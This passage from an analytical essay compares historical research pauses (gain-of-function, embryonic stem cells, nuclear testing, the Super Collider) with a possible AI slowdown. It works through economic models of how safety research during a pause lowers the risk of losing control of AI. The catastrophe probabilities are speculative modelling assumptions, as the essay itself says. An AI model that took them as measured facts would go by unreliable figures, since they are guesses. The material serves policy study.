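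Few projects had to stop. The NIH first identified 18 that might be affected, at 14 or more institutions. By comparison, the main funder, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year, according to Shea (2014), *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the NIH's director later put the number of paused studies at 21 and that 10 of them received exemptions, which left 11 on hold.

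Yoshihiro Kawaoka and Ron Fouchier stayed in their field during the pause on gain-of-function research. Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin, the best-known group, carried on with the nearest work it was allowed to do. It studied how mutations helped a bird flu enzyme to work in mammalian cells, using a system without live virus. When the pause ended, Kawaoka told CIDRAP (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*) that the team would now propose testing the same mutations in live viruses. Fouchier, in the Netherlands, hoped to resubmit proposals that the pause had put on hold.

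Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes other virologists affected by the pause. One virologist's grant for low-risk influenza research stopped for a few months, and another had to suspend all his laboratory work on seasonal flu. Seema Lakdawala, who opened her own laboratory in 2015, cut back her work with dangerous viruses and has remained cautious since.

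Researchers at the start of their careers had more reason to leave. *Additional Interview Data* (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016) summarised interviews with 86 people, including virologists, safety staff and officials. Some researchers were determined to stay in the field, but many had become less keen. A large laboratory with several projects could survive a pause, but a small one might have to close. Some senior scientists would no longer give students projects that another pause could interrupt. In an informal poll of students and postdoctoral researchers, more than a quarter said they were less likely to work on these viruses, 5% said they were more likely to, and half had not changed their plans.

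One laboratory manager used to spend 70% of her time training newcomers to work in a high-security laboratory, but by 2016 she spent only about 5%. The decline began in 2012, when the controversy grew and scientists observed a voluntary moratorium, so the 2014 pause can't be the only cause.

The government had paused this work over safety concerns, which gave it a reason to fund research on laboratory safety. It paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific for a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits. The firm concluded that human error was the main source of risk, but it could find only one set of error measurements taken in biological laboratories, so it had to take most of its error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power.

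*Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017), written by two members of the firm, found little federal spending on studies that could fill the gap. The White House's new guidance did not address the missing data. The paper asked for $5 million a year, about 0.1% of NIAID's budget. The firm is paid to do this kind of work, so it had an interest in asking for more of it, but $5 million was clearly affordable.

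Virologists could sometimes use weakened viruses as a safer method, but they did not know how well the results would apply to natural ones. Meyer and Casagrande heard that studies testing this were very hard to fund or publish because reviewers did not consider them ground-breaking. The pause made such studies more useful but did not change how reviewers judged them.

Researchers who feared more restrictions turned out to be right, and a student who chose another subject in 2014 because the rules might change again had made a sensible decision. After 2017 a secret committee reviewed the riskiest proposals. The NZ Herald reports that it had vetted only three projects, partly because some scientists shelved proposals that might have led to a long review. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) refers to a further notice in 2025 about suspending or ending such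 work. In July 2026 the government announced its first explicit ban on "dangerous" gain-of-function research, according to NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

### Embryonic stem cells, 2001–09

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists first isolated them from human embryos in 1998, but doing so destroyed the embryos. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on these cells to cell lines that already existed. The limits lasted until March 2009, but scientists could still use other money to create and study new lines.

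Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost. They counted how often later papers by American and foreign scientists cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells. They did the same for RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that also took off in 1998 but faced no new limits. If American citations fell behind foreign ones for stem cells but not for RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

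In 2002–03, American follow-on work was 59% lower relative to foreign work than this comparison would predict. The gap narrowed to an average of 29% in 2004–07 and was no longer statistically detectable in 2007. Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, and those who worked with foreign colleagues lost less than others. Furman and colleagues think the leading universities found other sources of money. The recovery began before much of the new funding from state governments arrived.

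Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall loss. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, and Americans' share was 34%, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because only 42 of those papers appeared in the first five years after the 1998 discovery, so even a severe early fall would hardly change the total. The two teams also measured different things, since a paper can cite stem cell research without being mainly about it.

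Both studies suggest that researchers found other funding despite the limits. State governments provided $250 million for this research in 2007 alone, and California and Massachusetts together came to produce 42% of the American papers. Almost 30% of American papers had foreign co-authors, mostly from countries with looser rules. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* even argues that the limits increased total funding by prompting states, companies and philanthropists to contribute.

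Not everyone could or would make the effort. The well-known neuroscientist Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was limiting his work in the field. To use the newer cells, he would have needed private money and a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment.

Other scientists could switch to stem cells from adults or animals, which many laboratories already used. Furman and colleagues did not use that research as their main comparison because they expected scientists to move into it.

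The limits also made a substitute for embryos more valuable. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic ones, and in 2007 his group and an American one did the same with human cells. But Yamanaka had chosen the problem before Bush's decision, and he worked in Japan, so the American limits can't have contributed much to the discovery.

### Nuclear tests after 1992

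The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before its last one of the Cold War era, in September 1992. Congress then imposed a nine-month moratorium, which President Bill Clinton extended. The halt lasted more than 30 years, although the United States never ratified the treaty that would have made it permanent.

The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore had relied on nuclear tests to check that new designs worked and that old weapons had no serious faults. When testing stopped, they needed another way to tell whether an ageing bomb would still explode as intended. Congress set up the Stockpile Stewardship programme for this in 1993, and by the late 1990s it was spending about $4.5 billion a year. Adjusted for inflation, that was roughly what the country had spent on its nuclear weapons laboratories and factories in an average year of the Cold War.

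The money paid for routine inspection and repair, and also for a lot of slow research. Physicists worked out how plutonium changes over decades, and in 2006 the government concluded that most of the plutonium cores in its weapons would last at least 85 years. Programmers built detailed simulations of explosions, and the government bought some of the world's fastest computers to run them. In 1996 one of these computers became the first to perform a trillion calculations a second.

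The largest project was the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, which uses 192 laser beams to compress and heat a tiny capsule of hydrogen until it fuses. Construction ran from 1997 to 2009, finishing years late and far over budget at about $3.5 billion. The laboratory hoped that by 2012 the fuel would release more energy than the lasers put in, but this didn't happen until December 2022. Few funders of alignment research would wait ten years after a missed deadline.

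The government waited because it still wanted the weapons and needed people who understood them, possibly at short notice if a fault appeared or another country resumed testing. When Clinton decided in 1995 to seek a complete test ban, he promised to maintain research in "theoretical and exploratory nuclear technology" that would attract and keep scientists. The laboratories' directors had wanted to continue testing, but they accepted the ban with this support.

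Most weapons physicists could also move to the new work without retraining, because they had always combined tests with calculations and could check their simulations against the results of old tests. The programme provided less work for the drillers, miners and construction workers who had prepared the underground tests, and the Nevada Test Site lost thousands of jobs.

### The Superconducting Super Collider, 1993

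The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, in an 87-kilometre ring under Texas. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and workers had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. By then the estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to about $11 billion.

When Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, it provided $640 million to close the site but set up no large research programme for the roughly 2,000 people who worked there. Nor did it give the billions it saved to other areas of physics. Physicists could in principle have moved to particle theory, which needs no accelerator, but no sponsor offered to pay hundreds of them to do so.

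Some scientists went to other accelerator laboratories, while many others left physics for software, finance and engineering. Employers there wanted people who could program, build models and analyse large amounts of data, and they could pay more than a university.

Some of the research eventually moved to Europe. In 1997 the United States agreed to contribute $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, less than 5% of what the Super Collider would have cost. American physicists worked on the experiments there that found the Higgs boson in 2012. But for people who lost their jobs in Texas in 1993, the agreement came four years later and the discovery almost 20 years later.

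### What made the difference

In the table, "slow work" means the long-term research that a halt made more useful or left open to the people it had stopped.

| Case | Did a rich sponsor want the slow work? | Expected end | Did idle skills suit the slow work? | Where most people went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | The NIH wanted tests of the hazards, on a modest scale | Within months | Yes | Back to the same research |
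| Gain-of-function research | Not enough to fund much of it | 12 months at first, then unclear | Partly: virologists could test safer viruses but were not experts in human error | Nearby virus research |
| Embryonic stem cells | Some wanted substitutes for embryos, but others paid for the restricted work itself | When a president changed the policy | Yes | The same research with other money, or nearby fields |
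| Nuclear tests | Yes, the US government | None | Yes, for physicists | Long-term research on the same weapons |
| Super Collider | No | None | Yes, for theorists, less so for engineers | Other physics or other industries |

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these features, especially because the nuclear laboratories had all of them in their favour. But the comparisons rule out some simple explanations.

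Even during a long halt, scientists need a sponsor who both wants slow research and can pay for it. The Super Collider's staff knew that the project would never restart and could have begun 20-year research, but nobody was paying for it. NIAID had a budget of about $4.7 billion, as large as Stockpile Stewardship's, yet during a pause over safety it appears to have spent little on measuring how often people make mistakes in laboratories.

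Suitable skills helped in every case, but they did not always lead people to slow work. Stem cell scientists had excellent skills for finding a substitute for embryos, yet many preferred to find another funder for what they were already doing. This fits Myers's finding that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change topic. The nuclear physicists changed their methods but kept the same subject, employer and sponsor, which must have made the move much easier.

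The expected length of a halt mattered most to people at the start of their careers. An established virologist could wait three years and then resume, as Kawaoka and Fouchier planned to do, but a student who waited that long might have no thesis. In AI, young researchers also have the most time to become experts in a slow agenda, so a slowdown of uncertain length might deter the recruits that theory needs most.

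### How an AI slowdown would compare

Lab delays are most like the recombinant DNA moratorium. In both, the people doing the work choose to stop, expect to restart within months, and look for practical precautions that would let them. OpenAI's new monitoring in August 2026 had much the same purpose as Curtiss's weakened bacteria. But Berg's group persuaded biologists around the world to stop at the same time, while a lab that delays alone has to worry about its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had even less time for slow work than the biologists did.

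Coordinated pacing with no clear end could have effects similar to those of the gain-of-function pause. Researchers would continue with whatever the rules still allowed, and safety research without exciting results might struggle for money even though safety was the reason for the slowdown. AI safety starts from a better position because it already has large funders, and labs harmed by their own AIs' misbehaviour have a commercial reason to prevent it. But both advantages mainly help near-term safety work.

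The virus pause also suggests that vague rules could stop some alignment research by accident. Meyer and Casagrande report that several institutions interpreted the definition of gain-of-function research cautiously and probably halted projects they could have continued. One biotechnology company paused types of studies that the government had exempted because it was worried about its reputation. A university might likewise avoid research on theories of deep learning if a law banned research that makes training more efficient and nobody was sure what the ban covered.

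If the United States alone put a legal limit on AI, researchers could work with colleagues in countries with looser rules, as they could under the stem cell limits, and those countries might see a chance to catch up. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people said that American reluctance had made regenerative medicine a good field to enter. The main difference is that Bush's policy restricted only federal money, so a rich university could legally pay for the work with its own funds. A law on frontier AI would restrict private companies too, and few philanthropists or state governments could pay for a frontier training run anyway. Capabilities research that needs little computing power would be much easier to continue elsewhere.

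An international halt could resemble the end of nuclear testing, the most encouraging case for slow agendas, but only if governments wanted to understand AI as much as the United States wanted working bombs. They might if they planned to restart AI development eventually and had agreed to wait until they could explain why it would be safe. They might also want experts available in case another country broke the agreement.

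Stockpile Stewardship is a better model for some kinds of alignment research than for others. Its physicists studied weapons that already existed and could compare their simulations with decades of test results. The closest equivalent in AI would be a long effort to explain the inner workings of existing models, including the ambitious interpretability work that Anthropic's team has moved away from. Parts of ARC's agenda would also fit, because ARC could check its predictions against real networks. Agent foundations researchers have no comparable test data, because nobody has observed an AI far more capable than humans.

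Frontier labs also have products to sell, unlike the weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore had one main customer and needed a new purpose when that customer stopped testing. A paused AI lab could keep selling its existing models and put many of its idle engineers to work on them. Most of the other institutions in these cases had no comparable source of income. University biologists depended on grants, and the Super Collider had no customers.

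This would probably prevent a sudden exodus like the one from Texas, at least while customers kept paying. It would also leave fewer people looking for other work. If a pause bankrupted a lab, its engineers would find new jobs more easily than the Super Collider's staff did, because so many companies now want people who understand AI. A theory group would have to compete with all of those companies to hire them.

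A government that wanted to repeat what happened in the weapons laboratories would therefore have to offer the labs more than survival, or fund the theory elsewhere. The second option would be cheap compared with Stockpile Stewardship. One percent of that program's cost in the late 1990s is $45 million a year, at least three times the estimated cost of all the slow agendas in Arb's survey.

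## How much would a shift of effort add to what a slowdown achieves?

If somebody did pay researchers to take up theory during a slowdown, the benefit would depend on how much protection safety research gives and on whether slow work could finish before the slowdown ended. Recent economic models address the first question, and simple arithmetic helps with the second.

### A lab that divides its computing power

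Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one frontier lab during the months when AI speeds up its own development. The period starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the top human experts at nearly every mental task. In the model, this takes 18 months at full speed, and the probability of catastrophe, meaning that people irreversibly lose control of AI, is 75%.

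The lab's computing power doubles every six months. The lab normally uses 50% of it for capabilities research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety research. Progress accelerates because computing power grows and better models are better at research, so the second half of the rise in capability happens in the last three months, when three quarters of the danger also occurs.

The danger comes from both using capable models and training them. Each month of use carries some risk, which is higher for stronger models. Training a stronger model adds further risk, and the total risk from training depends on how far capability rises, not on how fast.

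Safety research reduces both risks by building up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the danger of every later model by e^(−S). Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger. At the usual 5% share, a month of safety research reduces the danger of every later model by 8.3%.

Extra computing power for safety has diminishing returns. If safety research gets a share s of the total, knowledge grows at

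0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)

times its usual speed. The first 0.5 stands for learning that needs no dedicated computing power, such as what the lab learns from its deployed models. If the lab moved all its capabilities computing power to safety, the safety share would rise elevenfold, from 5% to 55%, but learning would only slightly more than double.

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The group that proposed Plan A guessed that the plan's limits on each company's risk would cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats those limits as equivalent to a one-year pause and calculates the 8.3% from that. The 75% and the 18 months are also the group's judgments, and the median probabilities in surveys of AI researchers are much lower, at 5–10%. The comparisons between policies are therefore more useful than the percentages themselves.

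### A year's pause with and without safety research

Gan compares two ways a lab could use its computing power during a one-year pause in capabilities research. It could use all of it to serve customers, or keep the customers' share unchanged and give the rest to safety. The table also includes a lab that doesn't slow down but raises its safety share to 25% by taking computing power from customers. The figures are percentage-point reductions in the probability of catastrophe, which starts at 75%.

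| What the lab does | Safety research as productive as Gan's estimate | Half as productive | A quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year pause, all computing power to customers | 12.3 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| One-year pause, freed computing power to safety | 54.8 | 35.0 | 20.8 |
| No pause, more safety research | 29.1 | 14.9 | 7.4 |

At the estimated productivity, the pause for customers leaves a 63% probability of catastrophe and the pause for safety leaves 20%. The 63% slightly overstates the risk for a lab that pauses and continues its usual safety work, because the pause for customers removes even the usual 5% devoted to safety. Still, most of the benefit in this model comes from how the lab uses the year, even if safety research is only a quarter as productive as estimated.

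A lab could also get part of the benefit without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that a lab should do this extra safety research early, because knowledge gained early protects against every later model. Customers would receive 11.5% less service during the 18 months than they otherwise would, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%.

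However, some goals take a minimum amount of time no matter how the lab divides its computing power. Suppose regulators want to keep the risk below about 5% a month. The lab then has to halve the danger of its final model almost six times. With all its computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. If safety research is half as productive, the work takes at least 34 months. Gan allows only 30 months before a rival could overtake the lab, so in that case no division of computing power would meet both limits.

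### A pause in which nobody learns anything

An early pause lowers the risk in Gan's model even if safety research achieves nothing. At the start, the lab's best AI is still fairly weak, so a year of waiting adds little danger. The lab's computing power quadruples in that year, so after the pause it gets through the later stages faster and spends fewer months with the most dangerous AIs in use.

Gan measures danger as a monthly rate and adds it up over time. At full speed, the total is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe. A one-year pause at the start adds 0.028 while the lab waits and subtracts 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the probability to about 70%.

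This result depends on the assumption that the monthly risk from training stronger models is proportional to the lab's speed. If the lab goes twice as fast, the monthly risk doubles but lasts half as long, so the total doesn't change. If doubling the speed more than doubled the monthly risk, the rush after the pause could make the pause harmful. Belrose had a similar worry about computing power that piles up while labs wait.

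A useless pause also helps only if it starts before about month 13, because later models are more dangerous to keep in use during the pause. Starting one in month 15 raises the probability of catastrophe by almost 8 percentage points. If computing power did not grow, a useless pause would only add a year of exposure.

Pacing, or slowing down throughout the period, depends more on safety research than an early pause does. A lab that paces but learns nothing spends longer at every level of capability. In Gan's example of compute floors, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 points if safety research is useless. A lab that slows down this way therefore needs someone to do useful safety research in the extra time.

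### When a rival is catching up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the model to two countries, one about six months behind the other. If both race, the probability of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for a year, the probability falls to 71% if the freed computing power goes to customers, and to 29% if it goes to safety research.

Those figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other country's AI. If it can't, the two pauses leave probabilities of 96% and 94%, so the leader's choice hardly matters. But if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the pause for safety leaves a 47% probability instead of 94%. This is a reason to publish safety research and to value theory that applies to any AI system, whatever its design.

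If both countries agree to pause, neither falls behind, but either might cheat. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later the follower starts a secret project, the less time it would need to catch up with the leader's frozen model. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause but less than six after two years, so the countries would need closer monitoring to deter it. Eventually the monitoring would cost them more than the agreement was worth. In Gan's main example, this happens 18.9 months into a planned 36-month pause.

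Matched safety research makes the agreement last longer. In the basic version, the follower builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's speed. An agreement that requires both countries to do the same safety research, and lets inspectors check it, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6% if both comply for the full 36 months. This makes the agreement more valuable to both countries, so they are willing to pay for monitoring until month 25.5.

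The extra six and a half months are only an illustration, because Gan had no evidence on how much countries value survival and control of AI. Gan also applies the one-third reduction in risk to a different starting risk, 10%, chosen for this part of the model. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, the basic version of the agreement would fail from the start.

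Still, the example adds a benefit that the one-lab model leaves out. Safety research can also lengthen a slowdown, which would give slow agendas more time.

### Theory and near-term work in one stock

Both models treat safety research as one stock of knowledge that grows a little every month. This suits near-term work fairly well, since a better monitor can reduce danger as soon as a lab installs it. But a slow agenda might give no protection for nine years and a great deal in the tenth. Gan also measures effort in computing power, which agent foundations hardly uses, so a lab could double its theory staff without changing any number in the model.

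One of Gan's variations comes closer to capturing the difference between the two kinds of work. If half of all safety knowledge loses its value as AI becomes more capable, the pause for safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by 42 percentage points instead of 55. If safety research also triples in productivity as models improve, the best time to start a one-year pause moves from the beginning to about month 9.

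Those two changes correspond to the disagreement between Amodei, who wants capable models to study, and theorists, who hope for results that outlast those models. But Gan's model applies the same loss to all safety research, so it can't be used to compare practical methods that soon become outdated with theory that lasts.

The formula for diminishing returns suggests that moving some people to theory would slow learning only slightly. If safety research used a quarter less computing power, the formula implies that learning would slow by 7%. If it also held for people, a quarter of near-term researchers could switch to slow agendas with a similar effect. That is a big assumption, since the researchers who switched might be the most capable ones, and the formula itself is a guess.

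### An illustration: an agenda that needs ten years

A simple example can separate slow agendas from near-term work. The numbers are invented. Suppose a theoretical agenda needs ten years at its present staffing, and four of those years are serial work. More people could share the other six years' work. With k times the staff, the agenda takes

4 + 6/k years.

If the staff triples, this comes to six years. With ten times the staff it is still 4.6 years, and no number of people can bring it below four.

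Suppose also that the work begins when the slowdown does, and that the theory is useful only if it is ready by the end. Newcomers can then affect whether it is ready in time only if the slowdown lasts between four and ten years. Any less is too short however many people join, and any more is long enough for the existing staff to finish without them. If newcomers triple the staff, they make this difference only in a slowdown of between six and ten years.

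The result depends heavily on how much of the work is serial:

| Serial years out of ten | Years needed with triple the staff | With triple the staff after three years of training | Minimum with unlimited staff and no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 4 |
| 6 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 6 |
| 8 | 8.7 | 9.1 | 8 |

In the training column, the existing staff continue both kinds of work for three years and finish 30% of it. The larger group then does the remaining 70%. With four serial years, this takes 4.2 years, for a total of 7.2 years.

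Supervision would slow this down further. If each existing researcher spends a day a week training each of two new people, the existing staff finish only 18% of the work in the first three years. The agenda then takes 7.9 years, so training and supervision cancel nearly half of the four years that tripling the staff would have saved.

If the existing staff can spend the training period on serial steps, which newcomers could not have shared, the agenda would again take six years, plus the time spent on supervision. Agent foundations may partly meet this condition, because definitions come before theorems.

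AI could save more time than recruitment. If it halved the time for every step, including the serial ones, the existing staff would finish in five years, which is sooner than triple the staff would finish without AI. If AI sped up only the work that can be divided among people, the project would still take at least four years.

If the slowdown could end in any year, a larger staff would improve the odds of finishing in time. The existing staff need ten years, and a tripled staff need 7.2 including training:

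| Chance of ending each year | Existing staff finish in time | Tripled staff finish in time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 47% |
| 5% | 60% | 69% |

Of these three cases, the shift adds most in the middle one, where it raises the chance of success by 12 percentage points. It adds less if the slowdown is very fragile, because even the larger group will probably run out of time, or if the slowdown is very secure, because the existing group will probably finish anyway.

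### Two years or eleven?

Amodei hopes for an extra "year or two", as quoted by The Indian Express. That is shorter than the four years of serial work, but it would add to the time researchers would have anyway. If AI would otherwise reach critical levels of capability in three years, a two-year slowdown would give them five. The agenda would still need six times its present staff from the first day, with no time for training.

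Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough for alignment research of any kind. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping the researchers.

Plan A allows much more time, because in the AI Futures Project's account it delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If work on the ten-year agenda began with the 2029 deal, the existing staff would finish in 2039, a year before superintelligence, and nobody else would have to move into theory.

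However, the theory might be needed sooner. Plan A lets AI reach the level of the best human experts by 2035, six years after the deal, and people may want to understand how to align such systems before handing the research over to them. A staff three times as large could finish just in time if the new researchers needed no training, but would be more than a year late if they needed three years of it.

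Starting before the slowdown would make a large difference. If work began at the end of 2026, the existing staff would finish at the end of 2036, too late for a 2035 deadline. If recruitment and training also began then, three times as many staff would meet the deadline, finishing in late 2034 even after allowing for time spent on supervision. But the new theorists would have to join more than two years before anyone knew whether the deal would happen.

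The pause might also end early. In Plan A it runs from 2035 to 2040, much longer than the 25.5 months in Gan's example with matched safety research. If Plan A's pause ended after about two years, in 2037, the existing staff would not have finished an agenda begun in 2029. Three times as many staff would have finished by then, even with three years of training, though only barely if supervision slowed the work.

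Some slow agendas may need far more than ten years. Suppose one needed thirty years at current staffing, twelve of them for serial work that extra people couldn't speed up. With k times the staff, it would take 12 + 18/k years. Plan A's eleven years would be too short no matter how many people joined. A twenty-year halt of the kind MIRI wants would be long enough only if the staff more than doubled.
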